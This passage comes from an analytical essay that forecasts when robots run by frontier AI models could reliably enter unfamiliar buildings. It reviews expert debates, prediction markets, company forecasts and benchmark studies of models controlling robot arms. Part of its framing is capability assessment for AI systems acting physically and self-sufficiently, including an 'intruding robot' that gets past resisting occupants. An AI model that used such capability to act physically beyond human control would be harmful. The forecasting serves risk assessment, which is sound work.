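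This would be hard to fix with more data. Suppose a robot meets 20 distinct situations on its way into a building, and its training covers 95% of such situations. If it fails in any situation its training does not cover, it gets in 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get in 90% of the time, it needs about 99.5% coverage. Because the missing situations are rare, new recordings seldom include them, and each further gain takes more data than the last.

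This objection applies directly to robots reliably entering unfamiliar buildings. It seems stronger for household work, though, because a home contains hundreds of kinds of objects and chores, while a building has only a few ways in, which are similar to those of other buildings. The main uncertainty is how much a new door can differ from the ones a robot trained on before the robot fails.

Doubts about data also don't necessarily favour a late date for robots controlled by language models. The Robot Report (2025) describes a heated debate among roboticists about whether to collect more data or rely on "good old-fashioned engineering", in which people program robots for real tasks. Frontier models are good at programming, so if engineering is the better approach, a model that writes and corrects robot programs might make progress faster than human engineers have.

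#### Brooks on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous however much investors pay to train them. Human dexterity depends on an elaborate sense of touch. As the editor Clara Collier understood his argument when she moderated *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, robots lack even the sensors to record the signals human hands rely on. A network can learn only from what its recordings contain. A video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so neither a larger model nor more videos would supply the missing information.

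Collier also gave the usual reply, that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with other kinds, just as engineers added laser and radar sensors to self-driving cars because a camera can't do everything a human eye can. Some evidence also suggests that robots can do quite a lot without good touch. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in October 2024, and according to Understanding AI, it is fairly clear that people were controlling them remotely. If so, the robots' hands were good enough for bar work, and opening most doors takes less delicacy than handling a full glass. Brooks's argument therefore applies mainly to small or awkward mechanisms, and to a language model that tries to design better hands.

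In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, hardware takes longer still, and reshaping an economy takes over fifty years. His example is self-driving cars. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, rode in a Google prototype on a Californian highway in 2012, and says the self-driving service in San Francisco is still tiny compared with the number of cars there.

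A robot that could get into most buildings would be closer to the prototype self-driving car than to the taxi service, so the relevant comparison is with the years before 2012, not with Brooks's decades of deployment. The twenty-five years between the motorway drive and the prototype are more worrying for optimists. How much of an equivalent period remains for robots depends on how far they have already progressed, and Brooks thinks they are near the beginning. He writes that demonstration homes are film sets with wide, clear walkways, and that he has seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, even with a willing householder.

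### Bodies or brains

Cotra, who works at METR, and Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated when AI could do without people. Cotra calls this self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that have their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, and could keep growing in number if every human died. She thinks it will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10–20% chance of never arriving.

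Neither figure is a forecast of entry, which requires only one robot body that people may build, charge and repair. A self-sufficient AI, by contrast, would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch chips, keep power stations running and repair the robots that did all of this. Cotra thinks it would need millions of bodies. Cotra describes self-sufficiency as a late milestone and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy.

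In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids are not yet useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the software. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, so good enough software would have robots to control. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. He doubts that robot hands can match human ones, and he points to energy use, reliability and the cost of repairs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades.

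Lee's strongest evidence is that some working machines have spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance, human labour and thin profits held them back. Those problems limit how many lunches the robots deliver but don't stop a robot from delivering one. Lee also expects ten to twenty years to pass between a working humanoid prototype with human abilities, which would be enough for entry, and hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots.

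His doubts about hands do apply to an intruding robot, but he grants that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. People won't fit bigger knobs for an intruding robot, but it can avoid any entrance its hands can't manage, while a household robot has to do its chores.

Lee also expects robots to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest. If entry follows this pattern, reliable entry with a person helping could come years before reliable entry without one. Self-driving taxis suggest that the gap can be long. Brooks points out that Waymo's driverless cars still rely on remote staff, who can, for example, tell them to ignore a traffic light that has lost power.

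### The reply from the faster side

Those who expect faster progress can answer the point about retraining with recent results. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced a model that could complete a new task after a single human demonstration, and Skild AI later claimed the same from one video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Understanding AI, which is generally sceptical, concedes that the state of the art in this area is advancing rapidly. If a robot can learn a new task from one example instead of hundreds, Hurst's objection is much weaker. But even one demonstration at the building where the robot is tested would be preparation, which the yardstick rules out, so the robot would have to apply what it had learned at other buildings. Generalist's chief executive says that new backgrounds are basically a solved problem for his company, but it is unclear whether a robot that has learned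 to open a zipped backpack could open one with buckles.

Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, says robot companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes, and he expects the makers of general-purpose AI to solve long-term planning. Understanding AI doubts that skills and planning separate so cleanly, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. This objection is fair for a task like rebuilding an engine over an afternoon, but it matters less for entry, which may take only minutes, as long as the planning model can identify why a step failed.

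In her reply, which is about AI in general, Cotra expects systems that can learn an unfamiliar task by reading about it, doing it badly at first and improving by trial and error. This ability would help a robot get through almost any door if nobody were inside, but occupants who want to keep it out may not give it time for many trials.

The best argument against LeCun and Brooks from people who expect shorter timelines may be that both base their forecasts on the speed of human research. Brooks's figure of ten to twenty years per idea reflects how long human researchers have taken. If AI automates research on the schedule discussed earlier, it could find the missing methods as well as improve the present ones. This argument is stronger against LeCun, whose solution is mostly software, than against Brooks, because the new touch sensors he calls for would still need physical testing.

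### Where the two sides part

Much of the distance between a forecast of 2028 and one of 2040 comes from people forecasting different events, such as one capable robot and a billion affordable ones. Once both sides are talking about entry, they still disagree on several questions of fact:

| Question | Early view | Late view | What it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a frontier model control movement well without much robot data? | Yes, soon | No, text and images teach too little about the physical world | Any entry with a frontier model in direct control |
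| Does skill carry over to doors and rooms unlike those in training? | Increasingly, from very few examples | Only to close variants | Reliable entry to unfamiliar buildings |
| Can cameras and simple sensors make up for poor touch? | Yes, for most doors | No, dexterity needs touch data that nobody has | Entrances that need fine handling |
| Are the bodies on sale good enough? | Yes, as remote control shows | No, hands and endurance fall short | Reliable entry, even with a person in control |
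| Can one model plan while another supplies the skill? | Yes | Only for short, predictable tasks | Recovery from errors without human help |
| Do failures keep falling at a steady rate? | Yes, as models improve | No, rare situations take longest | The gap between assisted and unaided entry |
| Can AI shorten the physical testing of new hardware? | Greatly | Only a little | Entry with a machine the system designed |

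Cotra and Lee agree on much of the evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make, and she would move her dates later if general-purpose robot skills stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee will watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and how much they cost to buy and repair. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. Numbers and prices are weak evidence of whether robots can get through unfamiliar doors. Repeated trials on such doors, with every failure counted, would be much stronger evidence.

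## Surveys, prediction platforms and past robot forecasts

Many of the people quoted so far sell robots or have publicly argued for one side. Larger groups have also given dates, but these need adjusting before they can be applied to the building-entry yardstick.

Most of these forecasts come from two websites, Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus combines its members' estimates and scores them once the outcome is known. On Manifold, people bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Anyone can join either site, and some of the robot questions have attracted only a few dozen people.

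### One question with four conditions

The most popular of these questions concerns the first "general AI system", and a robot is only one part of it. By 26 October 2026 about 1,900 people had answered, and Metaculus gave a median date of 8 November 2030. The middle half of the forecast's probability fell between March 2028 and October 2036.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the question's terms as of March 2026. A single software system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it as a machine. It must also average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions and pass a programming test. Finally, given suitable actuators and human-readable instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, at least once.

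The event happens only when a system satisfies the last of the four conditions, so it can't come before the robot assembly and will probably come after it. For any date t,

P(all four conditions by t) ≤ P(robot assembly by t)

The Metaculus figures therefore imply at least a 25% chance of the assembly by late March 2028 and at least a 50% chance by November 2030. The assembly may pass 50% before the whole question does. For example, if the assembly has a 60% chance of happening by some date, and each of the other three conditions independently has a 95% chance, then all four have a 51% chance (0.6 × 0.95³) by that date. The requirement for a single system could add more delay if the best robot software and the best conversational model are separate products.

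The gap may be small in practice, because frontier models already do very well on exams and programming. A separate Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI has easier tests and no robot requirement, and its median in October was September 2027. The robot requirement adds at most about three years to the forecast, because the two medians are three years apart and the stricter Turing test must account for some of that difference.

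Both medians move a lot. The Metaculus median for the general system was 2031 in December 2024 and February 2033 in June 2026, then moved 27 months earlier in about four months. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same terms, showed an expected year of about 2036 in April 2026. That figure is an average, and a small chance of a very distant date makes an average later than a median.

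A model car requires much finer finger work than most doors. However, it sits on a table in a place the organisers choose, and the robot may fail many times before the attempt that counts. The date could therefore be too early or too late for reliable entry.

### Questions about robots alone

The coffee test from *AI 2027*, set in an unfamiliar house, comes closest of these questions to unaided entry. In May 2026, a small market on Manifold put the chance that a robot would pass before 2029 at 73%. In July 2025, Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created* had put the chance of a pass by the end of 2030 at 71%, so the forecast date moved up by about two years in ten months.

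One success is enough to pass the coffee test. Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* also involves unfamiliar kitchens, but it requires the robot to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes in at least three of them and fail no more than 1% of the time. In September 2025 traders gave this a 24% chance of happening before 2030. The difference between 73% and 24% suggests that these forecasters expect years to pass between the first success and dependable performance, although the markets are tiny, their prices date from different months, and cooking twenty dishes takes more skill than making coffee.

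Forecasts for household robots fall in between. The median on Metaculus was August 2032, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2038. In December 2025, Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* gave a 49% chance of this happening before 2030, which puts its median more than two years before Metaculus's.

Other questions concern narrower abilities. In June 2026, the 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected this in August 2030, and by July the Metaculus estimate had moved to February. The forecasters listed work at millimetre precision as a cause of delay. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* concerns a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The estimated probability of such a robot before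 2030 rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. One argument for a high probability is that many robots already cost less than $20,000, so the open question is how well they will learn.

### Surveys of experts

AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times, asks about physical tasks such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee and assembling any LEGO set from its instructions. In 2016 the researchers' median estimate for laundry was about six years away, or 2022, but no robot could do it by then. In the 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is much harder than getting into a building.

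The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of computer scientists, economists and other experts, alongside "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes a question with three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slowest, autonomous systems in advanced factories still do only specific, repetitive tasks. The institute asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the closest to reality. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises this wording. An expert who thought the slow scenario 60% likely might expect nearly the whole panel to choose it once the outcome was known, and so answer close to 100%. The answers are therefore a poor measure of how likely the experts thought each scenario was, and they give no date for any robot.

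The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The definition requires AI to outperform a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so it leaves robots out. The median panellist gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

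The table compares the main forecasts with the yardstick. The last column gives the likely error from using each forecast as a date for the grade beside it.

| Forecasters and date | Event | Estimate | Closest grade | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | One system passes three tests on a computer and assembles a model car | Median November 2030 | Staged demonstration | Too late, since a person may control the robot |
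| Metaculus, October 2025 | A machine matches a kindergarten child at building with LEGO | Median March 2027 | Staged demonstration | Too late, for the same reason |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Robots on sale can build a personal computer | Median February 2030 | Staged demonstration | Too late; it needs finer hands and a product on sale |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A robot under $20,000 learns tasks from video | 74% before 2030 | Reliable entry with a person helping | Probably too early; it could learn other tasks and fail at doors |
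| Manifold, May 2026 | A robot passes the coffee test | 73% before 2029 | Reliable entry without help | Too early; one success is enough and nobody resists |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | Median August 2032 | Reliable entry without help | Probably too late, because of the range of chores |
| Manifold, December 2025 | Reliable, general household robot | 49% before 2030 | Reliable entry without help | Probably too late, because of the range of chores |
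| Manifold, September 2025 | Robot cook in unseen kitchens, with at most 1% failures | 24% before 2030 | Reliable entry without help | Too late |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | Entry with a machine the system designed | Much too late |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | Median 2050 (experts), if before 2100 | The design part of the same grade | Too late for design; physical testing left out |

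### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that today's humanoids will become dexterous, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has marked it himself every year since. Most of his dates are of the form "no earlier than". Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a further update in July 2026, give these results for robots:

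| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Brooks's verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to just inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; he expects none in use this decade |
| A robot gets around almost any American home, including steps and clutter | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product no earlier than 2030 | No demonstration; the product dates are "in real danger" |
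| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Suction grippers much better, fingered hands improving very slowly |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | No earlier than 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one kind |

A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. If no robot ever delivers a parcel indoors, "no earlier than 2028" will still count as correct, though it would have been a poor guide to timing. Brooks also set a latest date for some predictions, which is riskier, and his results on those are mixed. He expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and language models arrived in that period, though he did not know that they would be the next big thing. He also expected space-tourism companies to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, which will not happen.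 He concludes that he was slightly too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 probably thought him very pessimistic.

Brooks does not accept small four-legged robots as evidence that robots can get around a home, because their fast-moving legs are unsafe near children and they can only scramble. Neither objection matters much for an intruding robot, which could scramble up steps, so his verdict is harsher than the same evidence would justify for getting into a home. His newer forecast, that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, is also less discouraging than it sounds. He allows that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, and a robot hand with that improvement might be able to open many doors.

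### Company dates

Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, in August 2021 and said a prototype would probably exist in 2022. A prototype walked on stage in September 2022, and Musk then expected Tesla to take orders within three to five years. His later forecasts were more ambitious and less accurate. In April 2024 he told investors that Tesla might sell Optimus outside the company by the end of 2025. In January 2025 he expected Tesla to build several thousand that year and have them doing useful work. In January 2026 he acknowledged that the robot was still in research and development and was not doing much work in Tesla's factories. At Davos the same month he predicted sales to the public by the end of 2027.

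Sales were thus predicted to be about 20 months away in April 2024 and 23 months away in January 2026. The 2027 date has not yet passed. Forecasters on Metaculus were more cautious in October 2025. Their median date for sales to American consumers was May 2029, and they gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. The mass-production question requires the robots to work autonomously, without a person directly controlling them. Octagon AI's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* describes a market for 2026 with looser terms, under which pre-orders count as sales and another company's humanoid also qualifies.

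In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, predicted robots with human-level abilities that same year. By late October they had not arrived in any general sense. Epoch AI judged each task by the robot that did it best, excluding remote control, and found in 2026 that most handling of objects was still confined to laboratories. Even Wang, who was very optimistic by then, still expected the breakthrough to come later. Huang's prediction has two months left, but "human-level" is vague enough that someone could claim success based on a robot's running speed or finger dexterity.

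Brooks cites an unnamed chief executive of another humanoid company who expects the robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million machines. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made roughly 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. If that pace lasted through 2030, companies would have made about 22 million in total, and well over half would have to go to American homes to meet the forecast. Some executives are less hopeful. Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s.

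### Weighing a short record

These misses are a good reason to distrust the dates that companies set for their own products. If a forecaster's median dates were sound and the events were independent, five events would all come late only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But Musk's missed dates all concern one robot, and a single problem, such as difficulty with its hands, could have delayed them all, so they are closer to one observation than to several.

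Forecasts of early success are also the first to be tested. A 2024 forecast that humanoids would be doing useful factory work for Tesla in 2025 has already failed. A forecast of 2045 can be proved wrong before then only if the robots arrive early. The record in 2026 was therefore bound to contain more failed optimistic forecasts than failed pessimistic ones, even if the pessimistic ones eventually prove less accurate. Most of these forecasts also predate the frontier models that changed Wang's mind, so their failure is weak evidence about whether such models can operate robots.

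Brooks's forecast about a parcel robot is probably the most relevant result for entry, because the robot's task ends just inside a front door. Delivery companies would save a lot of money if such a robot worked, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain why there has been no convincing demonstration after eight years. However, Brooks himself judges what counts as convincing, and he runs a company that sells a different kind of robot.

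## Frontier models controlling robot arms

The case for a timeline of a few years depends largely on frontier models learning to operate existing robots well. Since GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, researchers have tested this mainly on tabletop robot arms, most of them simulated. In these tests the best models almost always reach for the right object but are much worse at grasping it. Astra's success rate has varied from 7% to 98% depending on the task, the robot and the harness.

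### One control cycle

Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, tested six frontier models on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks such as putting two groceries in a basket. One turn of their control loop goes like this:

1. The model receives the task, a text record of the attempt so far, and images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist. It also receives 12 numbers that give the hand's position and angle, the last gripper command and the measured position of each finger.
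2. The model picks a target position for the hand, in metres, and can tell the gripper to open or close. It also writes a short note on what it sees and why it chose the movement.
3. Software draws a straight line from the hand's present position to the target and divides it into small steps, 20 for each second of movement.
4. A standard controller works out how the joints must move to follow the line, and the arm moves.
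5. The new images and numbers go back to the model.

If the hand starts at p₀ and the target is p*, step i of n takes it to

p(i) = p₀ + (i/n)(p* − p₀)

The model chooses only p*. An average decision produced about eleven steps, or roughly half a second of movement. The model can use the finger measurements to check whether the gripper is holding something, which the images may not show. If the fingers stop apart after a command to close, there is probably something between them, and if they meet, the grasp has missed.

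An attempt succeeds as soon as the simulator detects that the task is complete. It fails if the model gives up, wrongly signals that it has finished, or runs out of its 80 decisions or 45 seconds of movement.

The arm spends most of an attempt waiting for the model's next command. Over 74 tasks, *AgentRoboCritic* measured a median of 31.9 seconds between an observation and Astra's next movement, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5, a widely used VLA. At Astra's pace, 50 decisions take about 27 minutes. The LIBERO-10 simulator advances only when the arm moves, so objects don't roll away or fall over during the wait, as they could in a physical room.

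Earlier systems left much more of the work to human programmers. Wu and colleagues describe a family of systems in which a frontier model writes a program that calls ready-made tools to find an object in an image, trace its outline, choose a grasp and plan a path for the arm. CaP-X, a 2026 framework for testing and improving coding agents that operate robots, belongs to this family. A model that works only through such tools is limited by what people thought to build. If the object detector doesn't recognise a latch, for example, the model can't use it to locate the latch. In the LIBERO-10 loop, the model finds the object, judges its distance and chooses the grasp itself, and software only calculates the geometry of the movement. This matters a lot for the forecast, because nobody can write tools in advance for every entrance a robot might meet.

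### Building a better harness

Wu and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a harness matter. They gave Astra 20 simulated tasks with three attempts at each, changed one part of the harness at a time, and usually kept whichever version did best. These were some of the main results:

| Change to the harness | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| The arm gets 8 steps to reach each target instead of 15 | 43% | 58% |
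| Astra uses its highest reasoning effort instead of medium | 58% | 65% |
| The wrist camera is missing | 65% | 30% |
| Images have 640 × 360 pixels instead of 224 × 126 | 65% | 83% |
| Astra may send several movements at once | 83% | 90% |
| A VLA proposes each movement and Astra corrects it | 90% | 97% |
| Astra decides when to let a VLA take over | 90% | 58% |

Each percentage comes from only 60 attempts, so a difference of less than about ten points could easily be due to chance. The effects of the cameras and of handing over to a VLA are too large to be easily explained by chance.

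The step limit mattered because Astra commanded movements of about the same length whether the arm had 4 steps or 30 to make them. With 30 steps the arm moved slowly and could run out of time, and with 4 it often stopped short of the target.

The camera results are easier to explain. A fixed camera films the scene from one side and can't show exactly how far the fingers are from an object, while a wrist camera points along the fingers. The larger images have eight times as many pixels, so the edge of a small object is much clearer.

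Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether one model can plan while another supplies the physical skill, and the VLA results bear on this question. Astra was bad at deciding when to delegate, giving most of the movements to the VLA even when the VLA's predictions were unreliable. Attempts took 4.4 minutes instead of 10.5, but a third fewer succeeded. When Astra had to check and correct every proposal, the pair did better than Astra alone, though the gain is small enough to be chance. Wu and colleagues suggest that Astra might delegate more sensibly if it knew the VLA's record of successes and failures. So far, the results favour having Astra closely supervise the VLA over splitting the work between them.

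Some plausible improvements did not help. The score was 65% without them, 62% with a separate planning stage, and 60% with a list of twelve reminders based on past failures. The reminders included grasping near an object's stable centre, which Astra had presumably already learned.

The finished system, Embo-Harness, then attempted all 120 tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and succeeded 83.3% of the time. The strongest earlier system, SenseNova-RoboRSI, had scored 57.1%, the best specialist robot model 42.9%, and π0.5 28.0%. None of the systems had been trained on these tasks.

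Embo-Harness includes the VLA that proposes movements, so the 83.3% success rate measures the VLA and the frontier model together. The developers also tuned the harness on 20 of the 120 tasks. If the system did as well on those 20 in the final test as it had during tuning, it succeeded about 81% of the time on the other 100, so the tuning made little difference to the total.

### Knowing where things are

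Wu and colleagues attribute Astra's success mainly to spatial perception, the ability to judge where things are in three dimensions. They think this matters more than knowledge of how a robot's joints move.

Astra did worse when it had to choose joint angles directly instead of hand positions. It succeeded 43–48% of the time whichever it had to supply, but when it had to supply joint angles, it usually wrote inverse-kinematics code to calculate them from hand positions it had chosen. It gave the angles directly only about 30% of the time. When the researchers ruled out inverse kinematics, success fell from 43% to 20%. Success also fell, from 58% to 40%, when Astra had to specify every small step of a movement instead of a target a few steps ahead.

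The researchers then tested perception separately by asking Astra to estimate an object's position. Raising its reasoning effort from medium to the highest level reduced its average error from 14.1 cm to 9.1 cm, and raising the image resolution from the lowest to the highest level reduced the error by the same amount. Both changes had also raised the success rate. In failed grasps, the gripper was on average 11 cm from the object, about the same as the error in Astra's position estimates.

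This evidence supports a role for perception but doesn't show that it is the main cause. Astra located objects better at high effort than at medium but completed fewer tasks (52% against 58%). The joint-angle test also partly tests arithmetic, since a person who knew exactly where a cup was would still struggle to work out seven joint angles without a calculator. The researchers accept that the interface and Astra's handling of numbers may explain part of the gap.

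An average error of 9 cm is also too large to explain a 90% success rate. The gripper in LIBERO-10 opens about 8 cm, and a gripper with a similar opening would miss most objects if it closed at Astra's first estimate of their position. Astra seems to succeed anyway because it can look again. After the hand moved closer to the object, the average error fell to 7.2 cm, and the share of estimates within 5 cm rose from 28% to 48%. In recordings of Embo-Harness, the first grasp often failed and later corrections succeeded. Repeated correction may therefore contribute as much to the success rate as perception does.

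If so, entry depends partly on how many tries the robot gets. It may not get a second try if it misses an object and the object falls, breaks or makes a noise.

### Four frontier models and the specialists

The studies above mostly concern Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested four frontier models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, and compared them with specialist policies (networks trained to control robots, such as VLAs) from the benchmark's leaderboard. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include partial credit, so they are higher than success rates would be.

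| | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Four specialist policies | 0.82–0.90 | 0.47–0.74 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.87 |

Argon ran at medium reasoning effort because it responded too slowly at high effort, so its scores are not quite comparable with those of the other three.

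Three of the four frontier models followed instructions almost perfectly, and better than any specialist. All four did worse than every specialist at manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping, inserting and using two arms together. Their scores varied a lot between tasks. They scored at least 0.74 at putting a block in a box and at retrieving a wrongly placed item, and did nearly as well at opening a door. They scored at most 0.24 at pouring out a workpiece, 0.20 at clearing a desk and 0.07 at sorting items continuously.

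Every frontier model scored zero at stacking bowls. They repeatedly tried to grip a bowl by its rim, missed, and ran out of steps. The same models scored between 0.67 and 1.00 at stacking blocks, so the difficulty was evidently the bowl's shape rather than stacking itself.

A more human-like hand did not solve the problem. Huang and colleagues gave Astra two dexterous hands and let it set 20 finger-joint angles on each. Astra brought a hand to the bowl and adjusted the fingers but never got a stable grip, even with extra information about the positions of its fingers and palm. This supports Brooks's doubts about dexterity, at least for a model that must write finger positions as numbers. It also suggests that a frontier model would currently do better with a simple gripper than with an excellent hand.

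Huang and colleagues examined the recordings and concluded that most manipulation failures came from a poor understanding of affordances, the ways an object's shape lets it be held or used. In one task, which was to hold a pot, Astra approached the pot at a bad angle when given the original instruction. With detailed advice on how to grasp it, Astra took the pot by its handles with both grippers and held it more steadily. If this case is typical, some failures come from missing knowledge that a few sentences can supply. The general reminders for Embo-Harness may have done nothing because they lacked this kind of detail.

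The gap between frontier models and specialists is hard to interpret because the specialists on the leaderboard kept their own training. On RoboLab-120, where no system had task-specific training, Embo-Harness beat the specialists by about 40 points. But RoboLab-120 consists mainly of picking things up and putting them down, which suits frontier models better than pouring or scooping does. Specialists probably still do better at tasks that resemble their training or need continuous control, while frontier models do better at new requests that need only simple movements. Getting into an unfamiliar building involves new situations, but it may also require more complex movements.

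The robustness tests repeated the instruction tasks under worse conditions. Changing the background and lighting lowered each model's score by 0.08 to 0.16. Poor images, with missing frames, a partly blocked lens or visual noise, lowered most models' scores by more. Astra fell from 0.99 to 0.68 and Sol from 0.96 to 0.18, though Opus still scored 0.76. A robot working outdoors at night would often have poor images, so scores from clean simulated cameras probably overstate how well it would do.

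### How grasps fail

*AgentRoboCritic* describes a way to identify which movements failed, which a success rate doesn't show. Astra had to generate a description of what each movement was meant to achieve, such as closing the gripper around a purple block. A second copy of Astra, the critic, then used images from before and after the movement to classify it as a success or failure. Across 12 benchmarks, this method found 12,163 failed movements with an identifiable type of failure. More than four-fifths came from one benchmark, RoboDojo, so the totals mostly reflect failures on that benchmark.

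A model that judges its own work may be too lenient. The researchers had people label 400 movements as successes or failures, and the critic agreed with 79% of the labels. It rated as successful only 19 of the 264 movements that people had judged failures, fewer than any other model tested, so leniency does not seem to have distorted the results much.

Failed grasps were the most common problem on most of the benchmarks. About three in five happened as the gripper closed, before it held anything. The gripper had typically reached the right object but pinched only an edge, or closed slightly above or beside it. Choosing the wrong object or order accounted for 0.2% of failures. That figure counts only movements that contradicted Astra's stated aim, so it excludes bad plans that Astra followed correctly. But the near-perfect instruction scores on RoboColiseum also suggest that choosing what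 to do is rarely the problem in tasks like these.

*AgentRoboCritic* attributes the missed grasps to small position errors, while Huang and colleagues attribute them to a poor understanding of how to hold objects. Sharper cameras and depth sensors would correct position errors, but a robot that doesn't know to hold a pot by its handles needs better knowledge. Both explanations could apply to a bowl, where the model chooses a thin rim and then misses it by a centimetre. The evidence for position errors is broader, but the critic's labels record how a grasp failed, not why Astra chose it.

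Astra was fairly good at recovering from failed movements and eventually corrected 58% of them. Half of its successful attempts included at least one. It completed 75% of attempts with no failed movements, 40% of those with one or two, and 13% of those with more.

The 58% recovery rate can replace the assumption in the earlier calculation about a five-step entry. If each step works 90% of the time and the robot recovers from 58% of its failures, each step eventually succeeds 95.8% of the time and the whole sequence 81% of the time (0.958⁵). This is much better than the 59% with no recovery, but well short of the 95% if a second attempt were as reliable as the first. The success rate would probably be lower than 81% at a building, where some failures, such as a fall, allow no retry.

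Recovery depended on the type of failure. Astra corrected 64% of failed grasps but only 36% of cases in which a held object or tool missed its target, and more attempts hardly helped. A robot can't correct for a gap of a few millimetres if it can't see it. On two benchmarks of tight-fitting parts, however, Astra completed 76% and 80% of attempts using cameras without touch sensors. In the trials by Huang and colleagues, it fitted a round block into its hole but couldn't line up a phone with its charger or a network cable with its socket.

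Some failures happened because Astra didn't detect what had gone wrong. In almost a tenth of the grasp failures, it continued the lifting or carrying motion even though the object was no longer in the gripper. On LIBERO-10, the models wrongly reported that they had finished in 287 of 1,400 failed attempts. An operator watching the camera feed would catch many of these mistakes.

### How much the harness contributes

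SenseNova-RoboRSI and Embo-Harness both use Astra, but they scored 57% and 83% on the same 120 tasks. The 26-point difference comes from the software around the model, including the VLA. This difference is as large as many gains between model generations, and it took weeks of engineering rather than a new training run. Current scores therefore likely understate what today's models could do with a better harness.

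The LIBERO-10 results show how a harness can limit a model's performance. Astra did best, at 44%, with Argon at 43%, while all six models at three levels of effort averaged 22%. They put the right groceries in the basket in 50–58% of attempts, shut a mug in the microwave in only one of 180, and never put two mugs on the correct plates. But on average the arm covered only 64–72% of the distance the models commanded, and at least a fifth of movements covered less than half. The models had reported this shortfall in their notes on failed attempts, and Espinola and colleagues confirmed it from the recorded positions, so some of the failures must be due to the controller. The images were also fairly small, close in pixel count to a setting at which Embo-Harness did 12 points worse than with its largest images.

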